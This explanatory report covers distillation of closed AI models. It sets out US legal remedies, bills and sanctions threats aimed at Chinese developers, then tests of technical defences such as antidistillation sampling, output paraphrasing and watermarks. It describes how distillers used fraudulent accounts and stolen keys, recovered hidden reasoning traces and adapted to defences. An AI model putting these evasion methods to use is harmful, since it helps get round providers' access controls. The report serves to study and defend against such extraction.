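Distilling a closed model usually breaks its owner's terms of service, but no American law specifically forbids it. The owners have to rely on those terms and on general laws about copyright, trade secrets and computer fraud, which fit the practice poorly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have sued any developer over distillation. The US government has threatened sanctions since July 2026, but by early December it did not appear to have imposed any for distillation.

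### What the terms forbid

The table gives the three leaders' clauses against building competing models, in the wording in force in 2025. The companies revise their terms often.

| Company | Prohibition | Exceptions | Regional limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customers may not "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | Business customers may train models that classify or organise data, if they keep them in-house, and may fine-tune OpenAI's own models | Supported countries only, which exclude China |
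| Anthropic | Business customers may not use the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves | Supported countries only, which exclude China; since September 2025, no companies with majority owners from excluded countries |
| Google (Gemini API) | Customers may not use the service "to develop models that compete with the Services" | None in the clause itself | Available regions only, which exclude mainland China |

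The word "compete" leaves a lot of room for argument. A hospital that trains a small model on GPT's summaries of medical notes may stop buying summaries from OpenAI, but the clause leaves unclear whether that makes the hospital a competitor. Moonshot and DeepSeek sell general-purpose models, so they could hardly claim not to be competitors.

Anthropic's regional limits are easier to apply to Chinese developers than its ban on using Claude to build competing models. A company in Beijing breaks the terms by using Claude at all, so Anthropic needs to know only who the customer was, not what the customer did with the answers. Proxy resellers make this harder by hiding the customer's identity.

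### Suing for breach of contract

To win a contract case in an American court, a provider has to show that the defendant accepted the terms and broke them. To recover money, it also has to show what the breach cost.

If a reseller opened the account, the developer may never have agreed to the provider's terms, and the provider would have to prove that the reseller was acting for the developer. A developer that buys old transcripts from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, has no contract with the provider covering those conversations. Even a provider that won in court might not collect damages, because a Chinese company may have few assets in the United States and Chinese courts decide case by case whether to enforce American judgments.

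Damages are also hard to calculate. Customers who distilled a model paid for its answers, unless they used stolen cards or keys. The larger loss would be the sales that the teacher's owner lost to the student model. To calculate it, a court would need to know how much of the student's ability came from the teacher, and no published study has measured that for a commercial model.

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, who study AI and intellectual property law, argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that many AI terms of use are probably unenforceable. One reason is that federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims, including contract claims, that would give a company copyright-like control over material it has no copyright in. They expected courts to be less likely to enforce clauses against building competing models than clauses against harmful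 use.

An AI company that marked its answers and found the marks in a student model could prove copying and still lose in court, as the lyrics website Genius did against Google. Genius suspected Google of copying its transcriptions, so it hid a pattern in the apostrophes, and the pattern turned up in Google's search results. Genius did not own the copyright in the songs, so it sued over its terms of service. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York ruled against it because its contract claim was too close to a copyright claim. An AI company could argue that its terms forbid building a competitor, which is different from forbidding copying, and some other courts have been more willing to enforce such promises.

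Henderson and Lemley found that model owners had suspended accounts for breaking their terms but had never sought damages or a court order. A later example suggests that the lack of lawsuits is only partly explained by defendants being foreign. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, recalls that Elon Musk, in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. xAI is American, rich and easy to find, and the two sides were already in court, yet OpenAI does not appear to have sued over the distillation. It may have doubted that it would win, or not wanted a court to examine how AI companies get their training data.

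### Copyright and trade secrets

A copyright claim requires a protected work that belongs to the claimant. Sokhansanj rules out such a claim against distillers because they never see the model's code and US law does not recognise an AI system as an author. A model's outputs are protected only where a person contributed enough of the creative work. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms weaken the claim further by assigning to the customer any rights the company has in the outputs. Patents don't help either, since copying a model's behaviour does not by itself copy a patented method, and the leading developers have not claimed that it does.

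A trade secret claim requires valuable information that the owner took reasonable steps to keep secret and that the defendant obtained by improper means. A model's ordinary answers fail the secrecy requirement because any customer can see them. Federal law also allows people to discover secrets by reverse engineering, and a distiller might describe its work that way.

The best precedent for the leaders is *Compulife v. Newman*, a case about a database of life insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the defendants allegedly used software to collect enough of them to make up a large part of the database. A federal appeals court let the trade secret claim go ahead. Sokhansanj thinks the case does not extend to distillation, because it concerned a proprietary database and also involved copied code. A language model writes each answer on request instead of retrieving it from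 a comparable database, so it's harder to say which secret the distiller has taken.

He accepts that hidden reasoning traces would be different, but in July 2026 he saw no evidence that distillers could obtain them. Two months later OpenAI described the campaign to extract its protected reasoning. No customer is meant to see that text, so OpenAI has a much stronger case for calling it secret than it has for ordinary answers. In court, though, OpenAI would have to show that the operators recovered the real traces and not a plausible reconstruction. To do that, it would probably have to give the other side's lawyers some of the text it wants to protect.

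### False accounts and computer fraud

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits entering a computer system without permission or going into parts of it that are closed to the user. Breaking terms of service generally does not violate it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money did not violate the act, because he was allowed to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account does not violate the act by training another model on the answers.

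The legal position changes once the provider has shut the customer out. In 2016, a federal appeals court in California ruled that a startup called Power Ventures violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when it kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. Sokhansanj cites a newer case, *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to get protected records. He therefore considers the CFAA the most promising route against mass distillation. Anthropic says that developers came back through new accounts after it banned the old ones, and that some resellers used stolen access keys.

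Civil claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act avoid some of the difficulty of proving damages. A company generally has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, which can include the cost of investigating an intrusion, but it does not have to estimate how much the student model improved.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) works best against whoever opened the accounts, often a reseller, and may not reach a developer that only bought transcripts. It is also poorly suited to getting a finished model withdrawn, especially once thousands of people have downloaded it. Just Security considers the CFAA a more direct fit than criminal trade secret law but notes that prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against anyone in China. Charges could still make it risky for the engineers involved to travel, or for a reseller to do business outside China.

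### The White House memo

On 23 April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4. In it he accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. He also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making smaller open models, a distinction that officials often left out of later statements.

The memo did not create an offence or impose a penalty. Kratsios said the administration would work with American companies to coordinate against the campaigns, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026). Antitrust law is one obstacle, because competitors that agree on which customers to refuse risk violating it. Sokhansanj recommends a narrow exemption or clearer official guidance, so that companies can tell each other about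 suspicious accounts. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment concerns collaboration over AI security risks and refers to antitrust law. The Congressional Record lists it as submitted and left for later consideration.

*AI Distillation Attacks*, an assessment by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, argues that the executive and Congress can both do more. IAPS had already recommended in March that the government consider trade restrictions on the companies involved and sanctions under a 2022 law against trade secret theft. Such sanctions, like a private lawsuit, raise the question of whether a model's outputs are secret.

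### Bills in Congress

The main proposal is H.R. 8283, U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. It would define a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed American model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model, in any of three circumstances:

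1. The distiller gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
2. It uses false or unauthorised credentials.
3. It breaks terms that specifically prohibit using outputs to train another model.

Officials could infer the purpose of requests from their volume, timing and concentration on particular skills, or from the use of many accounts together. The government could then act on the sort of evidence providers have, without having to prove what went into the student model. But a large testing programme could produce some of the same signs.

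The third circumstance goes well beyond anything the courts have accepted. A breach of a company's own terms would be enough to expose a foreign developer to sanctions, so Anthropic or Google could change what counts as an extraction attack by rewriting its terms. The bill also applies beyond China and Russia, because it treats any foreign person or entity that carries out such an attack as an "entity of concern". A French startup that trained on Claude's answers through an honest account could qualify, while an American startup that did the same could not.

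The government would have 180 days to identify distillers and the networks that supply them with accounts, and would then publish a list of the distillers. A committee of agencies would vote on whether to restrict exports to those identified, and the president could freeze their American assets. As introduced, the bill limits the export vote to campaigns that occur after this assessment, yet requires the vote within 210 days of enactment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the vote would cover only one month of campaigns. The power to freeze assets also covers earlier campaigns.

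The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43–0 on 22 April, so these details may have changed. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031. In June, Huizenga proposed adding it to the defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged the federal government to pass it.

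A less forceful bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that has helped open models develop.

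Pat Harrigan, one of the sponsors, told Johnson that China may prefer to stay six to 12 months behind and distil American models for 5% to 10% of what the leaders spend, then overtake them if the American market falters. That would be a ten- to twentyfold saving. Epoch AI's rough estimate of the saving in computing power was several-fold and probably less than tenfold, so the saving Harrigan described looks too high for distillation alone. His point about incentives doesn't depend on the exact number, because even a threefold saving would be a good reason to let someone else go first.

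### Sanctions threatened but not imposed

The government can act against particular companies without a new law. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software and technology. To add a company, according to Just Security, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests. The article argues that the accusations of February 2026 met this standard for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

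It proposes listing those three first. If they continued, the president would stop American cloud companies from renting them computers for training and would freeze the assets of the resellers and individual engineers. The last step would be to freeze the assets of the AI companies themselves. The steps are gradual because they are meant to change the companies' behaviour, so each would come with conditions for lifting it.

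Zhipu's record gives reason to doubt the first step. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. Eighteen months later Anthropic counted millions of exchanges from Zhipu, which has kept releasing strong models. Listing can make chips harder to buy, but it doesn't stop a company from reaching Claude through a reseller. Listed companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks, according to Just Security, and they can use data centres in Southeast Asia.

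Diplomatic concerns seem to have held the government back more than any lack of legal power. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list in June 2026, but the administration delayed doing so to avoid friction with Beijing.

The threats became more explicit after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business on 21 July that the government would examine leading Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and could impose sanctions, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The next day he added Entity List designations to the possible penalties, in a post that Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models*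 (2026) quotes. He limited the threat to covert, industrial-scale campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft". American courts have not decided that distillation is intellectual-property theft, so it isn't clear where that line is.

News broke on 24 November that the Commerce Department was adding Apex to its Entity List. Apex is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the company behind the largest distillation campaign in Anthropic's figures, but the listing concerned advanced chips rather than distillation. The official rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), cites a significant risk that Apex and six other companies would divert such chips to unauthorised users. It does not allege that any diversion took place. Alibaba says it will contest the decision and that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips, according to Stanciuc's *US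 blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026).

Four days before that news, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint report recommending that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction". The chairmen were still asking for penalties nine months after Anthropic named the first three companies.

### China's position and the talks

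After the April memo, the US State Department sent its diplomats a cable telling them to raise the subject with other governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. TechRadar reports that China's embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations and said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see the cable as an extension of American domestic policy into diplomacy, and they expect later export controls and sanctions to target models and algorithms more directly.

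China's commerce ministry gave the country's fullest reply on 27 July, calling the threat of sanctions a form of "AI hegemony" (Xinhua, *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms*, 2026). According to a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also said distillation was widespread in both countries. These claims are compatible, but the flat denial is hard to maintain because Alibaba researchers have published a paper about training on GPT-4's outputs.

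The same statement warned that China's Ministry of Commerce would take "all necessary measures" against any action that caused substantive harm to Chinese interests. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September China again warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. Retaliation against OpenAI or Anthropic would achieve little, since neither sells much in China. Just Security considers new limits on exports of critical minerals the more serious threat, particularly limits on heavy rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to separate. The US government therefore has to weigh possible harm to industries outside AI when deciding whether to punish distillation.

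The American and Chinese governments discussed the problem in Chengdu in July, but China made no concrete commitment. Asia Times, citing Reuters, reported that further talks on AI would take place in September, before President Xi Jinping met President Trump in the United States on the 24th. A deal may be possible on false accounts and stolen payment cards, which both countries can condemn without agreeing about distillation. But Beijing would have to police companies on behalf of American businesses that refuse to serve Chinese customers.

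### The accusers' own training data

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained their models on vast amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking. After Anthropic's first accusations, Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Many writers, artists and news organisations are suing American AI developers. Chinese commentators make a related complaint about development. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

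Just Security offers three replies: the Chinese developers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get past access restrictions, authors can sue American AI companies in US courts, and the government has its own interest in keeping these capabilities from China's military, regardless of what the companies have done.

The difference raised in the reply about fraud is real, and an American court made a similar distinction in a case against Anthropic. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training Claude on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. If the same reasoning applied to distillation, training on Claude's answers could be acceptable even if lying to obtain them was not. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because some of the scraping behind American models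 may also have violated websites' terms, as Just Security concedes.

The point about courts has some merit, since authors can sue Anthropic and collect, while Anthropic would have trouble collecting from Moonshot. National security is a reason for the government to act, but it does not rebut the charge of unfairness. It also justifies less government action than the companies might want, because keeping a model out of military hands serves a public purpose, while protecting Claude from a cheaper competitor mainly benefits Anthropic.

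Sokhansanj concludes that governments should punish fraudulent access without giving AI companies property rights in their models' outputs. The leading companies learned from public writing, open-source software and published research, and still improve their models with users' data. If the law stopped everyone else from learning from those models, it would concentrate the technology in the few companies that already have the most computing power.

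### What counts as an attack

Sokhansanj also objects to the word "theft", because the distiller takes no weights or code and the owner still has everything it had before. "Distillation attack" has a similar problem, because it can describe both a network of 20,000 false accounts and a graduate student who trains a small model on GPT's answers and publishes the result. The two cases involve the same method and possibly the same breach of contract, but they differ in deception, scale and commercial purpose.

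Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports H.R. 8283 as a starting point but wants changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research. The simplest change would be to drop the third circumstance in the bill's definition, a breach of terms of service alone, and keep the two that involve evasion or false credentials. The definition would still cover nearly all of the conduct that Anthropic describes, but it would exclude a foreign university that used its own name and paid for its own access.

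Supporters of a broad definition can answer that intent is hard to prove and that a narrow law is easy to evade. A developer could pay many small companies in permitted countries to collect answers honestly and pass them on. Sokhansanj would wait for a CAISI study of how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities before accepting stronger rules. One reason he gave for doubt was that DeepSeek, one of China's best developers, had used Claude so little by Anthropic's February count. The far higher count for July weakens that argument, though it doesn't show how much the exchanges help.

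### Who bears the cost of obeying

A rule that is hard to enforce mostly restricts the companies that follow it. Thinking Machines has American offices, investors and bank accounts, so Anthropic could easily find it and sue it for training on Claude's answers. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, runs much less risk. If Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot trained on Claude despite Anthropic's terms, while Thinking Machines followed them and trained Inkling partly on text from Kimi instead.

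The American open model Olmo 3 was also trained on output from Chinese models. The terms of service may not be the only reason developers choose Chinese models. Open-weight models are cheap to run in bulk, and a distiller can train on their output probabilities as well as their text. Thinking Machines might have chosen Kimi even if it had been allowed to distill Claude.

The terms of service put any company that obeys them at a disadvantage, whether it is Chinese or American, although an American company has more to fear from breaking them. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers in 2023 from distilling other companies' models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. Musk's testimony shows that an American company ignored OpenAI's terms.

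The leaders could reduce this cost by selling licences to distil. Anthropic's terms already allow it to approve exceptions, and H.R. 8283 would exclude training that the model's owner has authorised. But a licence would help a competitor, so the leaders have little reason to offer one cheaply. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee found that no American model matches the Chinese ones at the price and performance customers want, and they want the United States to build its own open-weight alternative.

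Without such an alternative, Western developers depend on Chinese rather than American permission. The committees say that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

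## Technical controls on access and outputs, and tests of them

With no lawsuits or sanctions over distillation so far, the owners of closed models depend mostly on controls inside their own services. Some controls limit who can send requests and how many, and others change what the customer gets back. Outside researchers have mostly tested the second kind. In most of their experiments, the defence either left much of the student model's gain intact or made the answers worse for honest customers too.

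### Who can ask, and how often

Providers first control which accounts can send requests. OpenAI's 2024 block on mainland China and Anthropic's 2025 ban on companies with majority Chinese owners both do this. In April 2025 OpenAI also started requiring organisations to provide a government-issued identity document to use some of its most advanced models through the API. These checks protect everything the model can do, including the ordinary answers that no later control can hide. They also shut out users with no interest in distillation, such as a hospital in Shanghai. They do little against stolen access keys, because the key's rightful owner has already passed the check.

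Rate limits, which cap an account's requests or tokens over a period, have long been standard in commercial APIs. They force a distiller to use more accounts. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a daily cap of 200 per account would have forced it to go from 3,500 accounts to about 15,000, which a large reseller network could manage. The same cap would stop an honest programmer after four tasks if their coding agent sent 50 requests per task.

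### Finding accounts that work together

Providers therefore look for accounts that behave as a group. Google says it recognised the February 2026 campaign in real time, and it advises other companies that sell access to models to monitor their APIs for similar patterns.

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, warned that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate activity too. This is hard to avoid because distillers are rare. Suppose 20,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. It will flag 18,000 distiller accounts and 99,800 honest ones. Examining accounts in groups reduces such mistakes, since few strangers share a payment card and send similar prompts at the same time.

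A single request often doesn't reveal whether the sender is distilling the model. A mathematician who wants the steps of a proof and a company collecting proofs for training may send the same words. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recommend more work on defences that examine many related requests together. They think existing systems of this type mostly identify campaigns afterwards, although Google's account suggests at least one exception. Early detection matters because a ban stops further collection but cannot take back the answers a distiller already has.

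*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes another proposal, which would make detection less important. The provider would link the random choices behind its answers to similar prompts, even when the prompts come from different accounts. An individual customer would notice no change, but a network of accounts should get less variety than it would from independent answers.

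### Hiding the reasoning

Providers can limit how much of a model's output they return. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were hiding or summarising their models' raw reasoning. Many providers have restricted token probabilities, which were once widely available (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*). Starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic has also removed an option that let customers write the beginning of Claude's reply.

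Claude's API returns a "thinking signature", a reference the service uses to find the full reasoning when the customer continues the conversation. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this control and recovered reasoning traces, and that it is introducing stronger protection.

A follower may be able to distill a model from summaries of its reasoning even when the full traces are hidden. Javaheri and colleagues compared students trained on full traces with students trained on material derived only from the summaries and final answers that customers can see. In a test with an open teacher model, providing only summaries seemed to offer some protection immediately after distillation. But after the same reinforcement learning, the two students did about equally well on hard mathematics problems, and both beat a student trained without distillation. The researchers also found that the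 two approaches performed about equally with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

A plausible explanation is that even rough examples help the student model achieve its first successes, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen. Javaheri and colleagues say that all earlier published tests of defences, including one in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, stopped before reinforcement learning. Their own student models had at most 3 billion parameters and learned only mathematics, so the result may not hold for a frontier-sized model learning to carry out long tasks.

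Summaries can also keep a model from exposing sensitive material, such as memorised passwords, that appears in its reasoning. But they can leave out steps that a customer needs to check the answer, or introduce errors.

### Antidistillation sampling

Some providers do more than hide text. Libon and colleagues report that source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked in March 2026 and showed that the company inserts descriptions of non-existent tools into some sessions. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a more ambitious method. Antidistillation sampling, or ADS, changes the teacher model's choice of words so that the text stays useful to a reader but harms a student model trained on it.

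The provider doesn't know which student a follower will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. It measures the proxy's loss, a number that rises as the model gets worse, on a set of problems. It then makes a second copy of the proxy and moves that copy's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For each candidate token, it compares the probabilities that the two copies give:

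Δ(token) = [log p(token | worsened proxy) − log p(token | proxy)] / ε

Here ε is the size of the change to the parameters. A positive Δ means that the worsened copy is more likely to write the token, so training a student on that token should worsen the student's performance. This shortcut works because, for small changes, the amount that training on a token worsens the model equals the amount that worsening the model raises the token's probability. Without the shortcut, the provider would have to train and test the proxy separately for every possible next token.

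The provider then chooses the next token with a probability proportional to:

exp(log p(token | teacher) / T + λ × Δ(token))

T is the temperature, as before, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose T is 1 and a model explaining a calculation has written "To find the yearly total, we …". "Multiply" is the clearest continuation, "take" could also begin a correct step, and "purple" is nonsense.

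| Next word | Teacher's probability | Δ | Probability at λ = 0.5 | Probability at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multiply | 70% | −1 | 44% | 7% |
| take | 25% | +1 | 42% | 49% |
| purple | 5% | +2 | 14% | 44% |

Without the defence, the average Δ is −0.35, so training on this word helps the student. At λ = 0.5 the average becomes +0.27 and training on the word slightly harms the student, but the reader gets nonsense about one time in seven instead of one in twenty. At λ = 1.5 the average rises to +1.30, and the text is nearly useless to everyone.

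In the Carnegie Mellon experiments, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the proxy was a Qwen model and the final student was a Llama model. At one setting, the teacher answered 70% of problems correctly, while its students did worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature instead did students as much harm only when it cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. So the defence worked on a student from a different model family than the proxy, although it made the teacher less accurate.

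### DistillGuard's nine defences

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested simpler ways of changing an answer after the model has written it. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which trained on the teacher's answers to 10,000 mathematics, programming and general prompts. Jiang used two measures:

distillation effectiveness (DE) = student's score with the defence / student's score without it

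distillation cost (DC) = 1 − teacher's score with the defence / teacher's score without it

A provider wants both to be low. The first three columns below give the student's scores on competition mathematics, programming and open-ended conversation, and the last two give averages over those tests.

| Defence | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval+ (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | DE | DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
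| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 1.000 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 0.990 | 0.030 |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 0.978 | 0.034 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 1.012 | 0.070 |
| 5% of answers made wrong | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 0.979 | 0.017 |
| 15% made wrong | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 0.962 | 0.052 |
| 30% made wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 0.980 | 0.098 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 0.811 | 0.311 |
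| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 0.986 | 0.046 |
| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 0.985 | 0.014 |

Across the 27 combinations of defence and test, only removing the working had a large effect, and only in mathematics. Deliberate errors made the student model slightly worse at conversation but barely changed its performance in mathematics or programming. Jiang concludes that defences applied to a model's output are generally insufficient, because answers useful to customers are usually useful for training too.

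That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than the table suggests. DE compares final scores, not gains, and Jiang deliberately chose a student that was already capable. If the student had scored 65 in mathematics before distillation, a defence that stopped it from learning anything would still have a DE of 0.96, well within the range that Jiang treats as failure.

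The one apparent success is also doubtful. That defence deletes the working after the teacher has answered, so it should not make the final answers less accurate. Yet the teacher's mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The deletion step probably lost or garbled many answers. If so, the student trained on broken examples, and the measured benefit of hiding the working is too high.

Jiang also tested only a follower that asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets, and the teacher and student came from the same model family. A more careful follower would probably do better against these defences, while a student from another family might do worse.

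### Tests with followers who adapt

Two groups retested ADS in 2026 with more capable followers. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) treats distillation as a contest in which the provider chooses how far to depart from its normal answers and the follower chooses how best to use what it receives. The researchers trained one student naively and another to adapt to the defence. Both students had the same answers from the teacher, so adapting required no extra requests.

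They also designed a cheaper defence, called Product-of-Experts (PoE), which mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker proxy:

p(released) ∝ p(teacher)^(1−γ) × p(proxy)^γ

Suppose there are only two possible next words, and the teacher assigns the right one a probability of 90% while the proxy assigns it 30%. At γ = 0.65, the setting used for the school problems below, the released model chooses the right word 55% of the time. Where the two models agree, mixing them changes the teacher's output little. In effect, the provider makes its model somewhat more like one the follower could already have.

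| Test and defence | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Naive student (%) | Adaptive student (%) | Time to generate an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K), none | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1× |
| School maths, ADS | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.93× |
| School maths, PoE | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.64× |
| Competition maths (MATH), none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1× |
| Competition maths, ADS | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.85× |
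| Competition maths, PoE | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.33× |

On school mathematics, ADS seemed to lower the student's score by 23 points and the teacher's by 5, but it lowered the adaptive student's score by only about 5. It also made each answer take nearly three times as long to produce, which would be a large expense for a service with millions of customers. Allouah and colleagues consider their results a lower limit on what a follower could recover, because their student adapted in only one simple way.

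Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence means little unless those making it state how many requests the follower can make, how many distinct prompts it has and which interface features it can use. They tested ADS at five strengths, all of which left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy on school mathematics. When the follower made at least twice as many requests as it had prompts, it almost fully overcame the defence at the three weakest strengths. With one more interface feature and enough requests, it nearly overcame the defence at all five.

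Their study also shows why a provider can't easily combine ADS with strict rate limits. A defence that lowers accuracy makes honest customers send more requests, because they ask again when they get a wrong answer. When the researchers limited the follower to the number of requests such a customer would make, it still recovered almost everything at the stronger settings.

Reinforcement learning weakens ADS further. Javaheri and colleagues applied ADS at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained under the two weaker settings did almost as well as a student of the undefended teacher. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, and it made the teacher too poor to sell.

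### Defences that a reader might not notice

Garbled text puts off customers and lets a follower see that something is wrong. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should measure whether the reasoning stays fluent and usable, as well as whether the final answer is right. Hartman and colleagues show an ADS trace in which the reasoning about an arithmetic problem involving a man's drinks turns into repeated, meaningless words.

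Their alternative, called TARS, deletes selected sentences from a finished trace, mainly those in which the model plans, expresses doubt or checks itself. The final answer doesn't change, so the teacher's accuracy on competition mathematics stayed at 54.7% however many sentences TARS deleted. More deletions made students perform worse, but they also made the traces worse. The traces' score for coherence, fluency and completeness, as graded by a model, fell from 4.62 to 4.34 when TARS removed up to five sentences, and to 2.56 when it removed up to 30.

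Hartman and colleagues report that TARS remained effective against two adaptive followers that partly defeated ADS. But their comparison may be unfair to ADS, because at a strength of 0.08 their ADS teacher solved only 38.6% of school mathematics problems, while Libon and colleagues' teacher kept at least 70% at similar and higher strengths. They also did not test whether the damage to TARS students persists after reinforcement learning.

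*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) instead distorts the style and structure of the reasoning. Student models still did worse after an older program had reworded the traces, although the paper treats that program as a weak attack. Both methods also assume that the provider shows its model's reasoning in full, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer do.

Refusing a whole subject is a blunter control. Anthropic's Fable 5 blocks many cybersecurity requests, as Zhipu found when it tried to distil the model. Javaheri and colleagues think this is sensible in a dangerous field, even though security professionals lose legitimate help. No developer could refuse general programming requests in the same way without giving up the product.

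### Watermarks in a student

Unlike most altered outputs, watermarked answers remain usable. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, mainly so that people can identify AI-written text. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text should contain about equal numbers from each. Someone with the key can count the favoured words, G, among n words and calculate:

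z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

If a student trained on marked text chooses favoured words 52% of the time, 1,000 words give a z of about 1.3, which could easily be chance. With 100,000 words, z is about 12.6, so a provider can find a faint mark by collecting enough text from the student. The formula assumes that each choice is independent, so a real test has to allow for repeated phrases.

Watermarks do little harm to honest customers, though a strong one can make the text worse. Account-specific marks would also let the provider identify the customer behind an anonymous article. Javaheri and colleagues warn that subtle patterns in text are fragile. Jiang recommends watermarking as an alternative to changing the content of answers but did not test it. Even successful detection would come after the student model had learned from the answers.

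### Why the weakest provider matters

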